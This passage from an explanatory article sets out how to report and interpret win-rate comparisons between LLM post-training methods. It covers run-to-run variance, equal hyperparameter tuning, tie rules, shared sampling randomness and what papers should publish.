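None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 methods and tested it on school mathematics. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. The best alternative in its table scored 4.1 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for 19 comparisons. These are accuracy scores rather than win rates, but a different random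 seed can also change how well a model writes. An evaluator who trains only one model with each method can show that one model beats another, but has weaker evidence that one method beats another.

### Tuning the rival

A direct comparison can still exaggerate a gain if the competing method is badly tuned. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods that train a model directly on preference pairs. They tuned every method over the same search space, with at least six values of the training parameter β and four learning rates.

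The original form of the ASFT method has no β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and the dataset's summaries as the baseline, tuning β raised the win rate by 43.4 points for ASFT and by 7.0 points for ORPO, another method.

After tuning, DPO won 91.2% of the time and ASFT 87.2%. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that DPO would beat the tuned ASFT in about 60% of direct comparisons, but the untuned version in about 93%. Both results would appear in a paper as "DPO against ASFT", so readers need to know how many settings the researchers tried for each method.

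Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that many reported advantages disappear when the methods are tuned equally, but some differences remained. With an 8-billion-parameter model, methods that compare the two answers in a pair did better on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard than methods that score each answer separately. This strengthens the case for equal tuning, since a careful comparison can still reveal a real difference.

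### What to publish

The following information lets readers interpret a win rate and check it for themselves.

| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The baseline's exact version, prompt, temperature and length limit | A change in any of these can move the win rate without any change in the candidate |
| The settings tried for the new method and its strongest rival | An untuned rival is easy to beat |
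| Wins, ties and losses | Readers can apply the same tie rule to results from different papers |
| Results for each answer order | Readers can see how many verdicts depend on position |
| The number of prompts and a 95% interval | Readers can judge whether chance could explain the gain |
| Average answer lengths for both sides | The judge may have rewarded longer answers |
| The judge's exact version and full instructions | Others can repeat the test or try a different judge |
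| All the answers, with the verdict for each prompt | Others can run a paired test, split the results by topic or judge the answers again |

A safety evaluation should also report how often each model gives harmful answers.

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) follow much of this advice in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. They trained a small Arabic-English model to follow principles drawn from Islamic ethics. One version learned from example answers that experts had written or approved, and another learned from the same examples plus pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Three experts, who didn't know which model had written which answer, compared both versions with a baseline on 150 prompts. They could choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers had failed.

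The examples-only version won 51.3% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 14.4%. The version with preference training won 45.8% and lost 12.7%. Sencar and colleagues report every outcome, so we can recalculate these results under other rules, treating "both failed" as a tie.

| Rule | Examples only | Examples and preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Only wins count | 51.3% | 45.8% |
| A tie counts as half a win | 68.4% | 66.6% |
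| Ties drop out | 78.1% | 78.3% |

Depending on the rule, the examples-only version leads by 5.5 points, leads by 1.8 points or trails slightly. In a direct comparison, the version with preference training won 28.0% of the time and lost 20.9%, a difference that also wasn't statistically significant. A paper that reported only the first row would have made the preference training look harmful.

Sencar and colleagues also disclose weaknesses in their evidence. The baseline's answers averaged 152 words, while the new models' averaged about 340, and longer answers were more likely to win. The experts often disagreed about individual prompts, and they had helped define the principles they were judging. The large lead over the baseline is convincing evidence that these experts preferred the new models, but it doesn't show how much of that preference was due to length.

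### Shared randomness in text generation

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so a model can win on a prompt because it happened to write one of its better answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the models under comparison the same random numbers.

In their method, the sampler adds a random number u_t to the logarithm of each token's probability p_t and picks the token with the highest total:

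next token = the t with the largest value of ln(p_t) + u_t.

If two identical models use the same random numbers u_t, they write identical answers and always tie. With separate random numbers, each would win some of the time.

In an invented example, a prompt has one good answer and one bad one. Model A gives the good answer 60% of the time, and model B 50%.

| Random numbers | A wins | B wins | Tie |
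|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 50% |
| Shared | 60% − 50% = 10% | 0% | 90% |

With shared numbers, A gives the good answer whenever B does, so B never wins. A still leads by 10 points, but its share of wins falls from 30% to 10%.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that sharing the random numbers can change a ranking. In their example with three models and two prompts, the third model has the highest average win rate with separate numbers, but the first does with shared ones. This reversal depends on counting only wins. If a tie counts as half a win, the first model leads in both cases, with 50.4% against 50.0% and 49.6%. Counting ties this way doesn't always prevent a reversal, because answers can have more than two levels of quality.

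They also tested six Llama models on 500 questions, using ten random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. Three of the models were compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter one. With separate random numbers, the original 8-billion-parameter model and its mildest compression were statistically level, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared numbers, they scored 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone. (All these figures are low because they count only wins.)

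Sharing random numbers requires no extra computation, since the evaluator only has to use the same seed with a suitable sampler. But the models must have the same token vocabulary, and the evaluator must control how they sample. Both conditions are easy to meet when the two methods start from the same model, but sharing is impossible if the baseline's answers come from a file.

Using the same random numbers for both models removes some of the luck from the comparison, while using separate numbers better represents a user who asks each model once. Either approach is acceptable, but a paper should say which it used, and readers shouldn't compare win rates from one approach with win rates from the other, especially if those rates count only wins.

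### An inflated claim, rewritten

The results for A and B could lead to this headline claim:

> Method A sets a new state of the art in alignment, with a win rate of 92%.

The figure is correct, but the sentence omits the baseline, and B's 91% against the same baseline gives no good reason to call A the state of the art. A more accurate version, with some further invented details, would be:

> On 500 prompts, the judge preferred A's answers to B's on 245 and B's to A's on 175. On the other 80, its choice depended on the order of the answers. With these counted as ties, A's win rate over B is 57.0% (95% interval: 53.0% to 61.0%). Both methods were tuned over the same 12 training settings. A's answers averaged 262 words and B's 255. Against the starting model, A's win rate was 92.0% and B's was 91.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Each method had one final training run, so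 the result may not hold for another run.

An abstract has room for only a shorter version: "On 500 prompts, A had a 57% win rate over a tuned version of B, with ties counted as half (95% interval: 53% to 61%), according to one judge." This is much less impressive than 92%, but a developer who already uses B can use it to decide whether A is worth trying. The paper can give the judge's name and version and the remaining details beside the main results table.

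### What these rules cost a small laboratory

Most of these rules take very little work to follow. The evaluator already has the counts, the answer lengths, the versions and the verdicts for each prompt, and only needs to publish them. *evalci* (2026) describes a small Python library that calculates intervals and paired tests from a table of results. The library doesn't need a GPU and takes less than five minutes to install.

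A direct comparison needn't take more judge calls than an indirect one. Judging A against B on 500 prompts in both orders takes 1,000 calls, the same number as judging each of them against a weak baseline in only one order. The indirect comparison also requires the evaluator to obtain the baseline's answers.

A second judge doubles the number of calls but is probably a better use of money than more prompts. By Anand's estimates, adding a judge lowers the smallest detectable difference on 500 prompts from 10.1 points to 7.5, while increasing the prompts to 805 with one judge lowers it only to 9.8. The second judge should preferably come from a different developer, since Anand found that judges from the same model family agree more.

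Tuning the rival method is the expensive part. A search like Gorbatovski and colleagues' takes at least 24 training runs per method, which a small laboratory may not be able to afford. Such a laboratory can instead start from settings already tuned for a similar model, use a released model trained with the rival method, or try just three settings for each method. A small search is fair if it is the same for both methods, but the paper should say that more tuning might change the result.

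Repeating the training several times is expensive, and a laboratory that can't do it should limit its claim to the particular models it trained. It can save money on judging by using fewer prompts, but the confidence interval will be wider. With 100 prompts and no ties, a 57% win rate has a margin of error of 9.7 points, so the test is too small to tell the two models apart.
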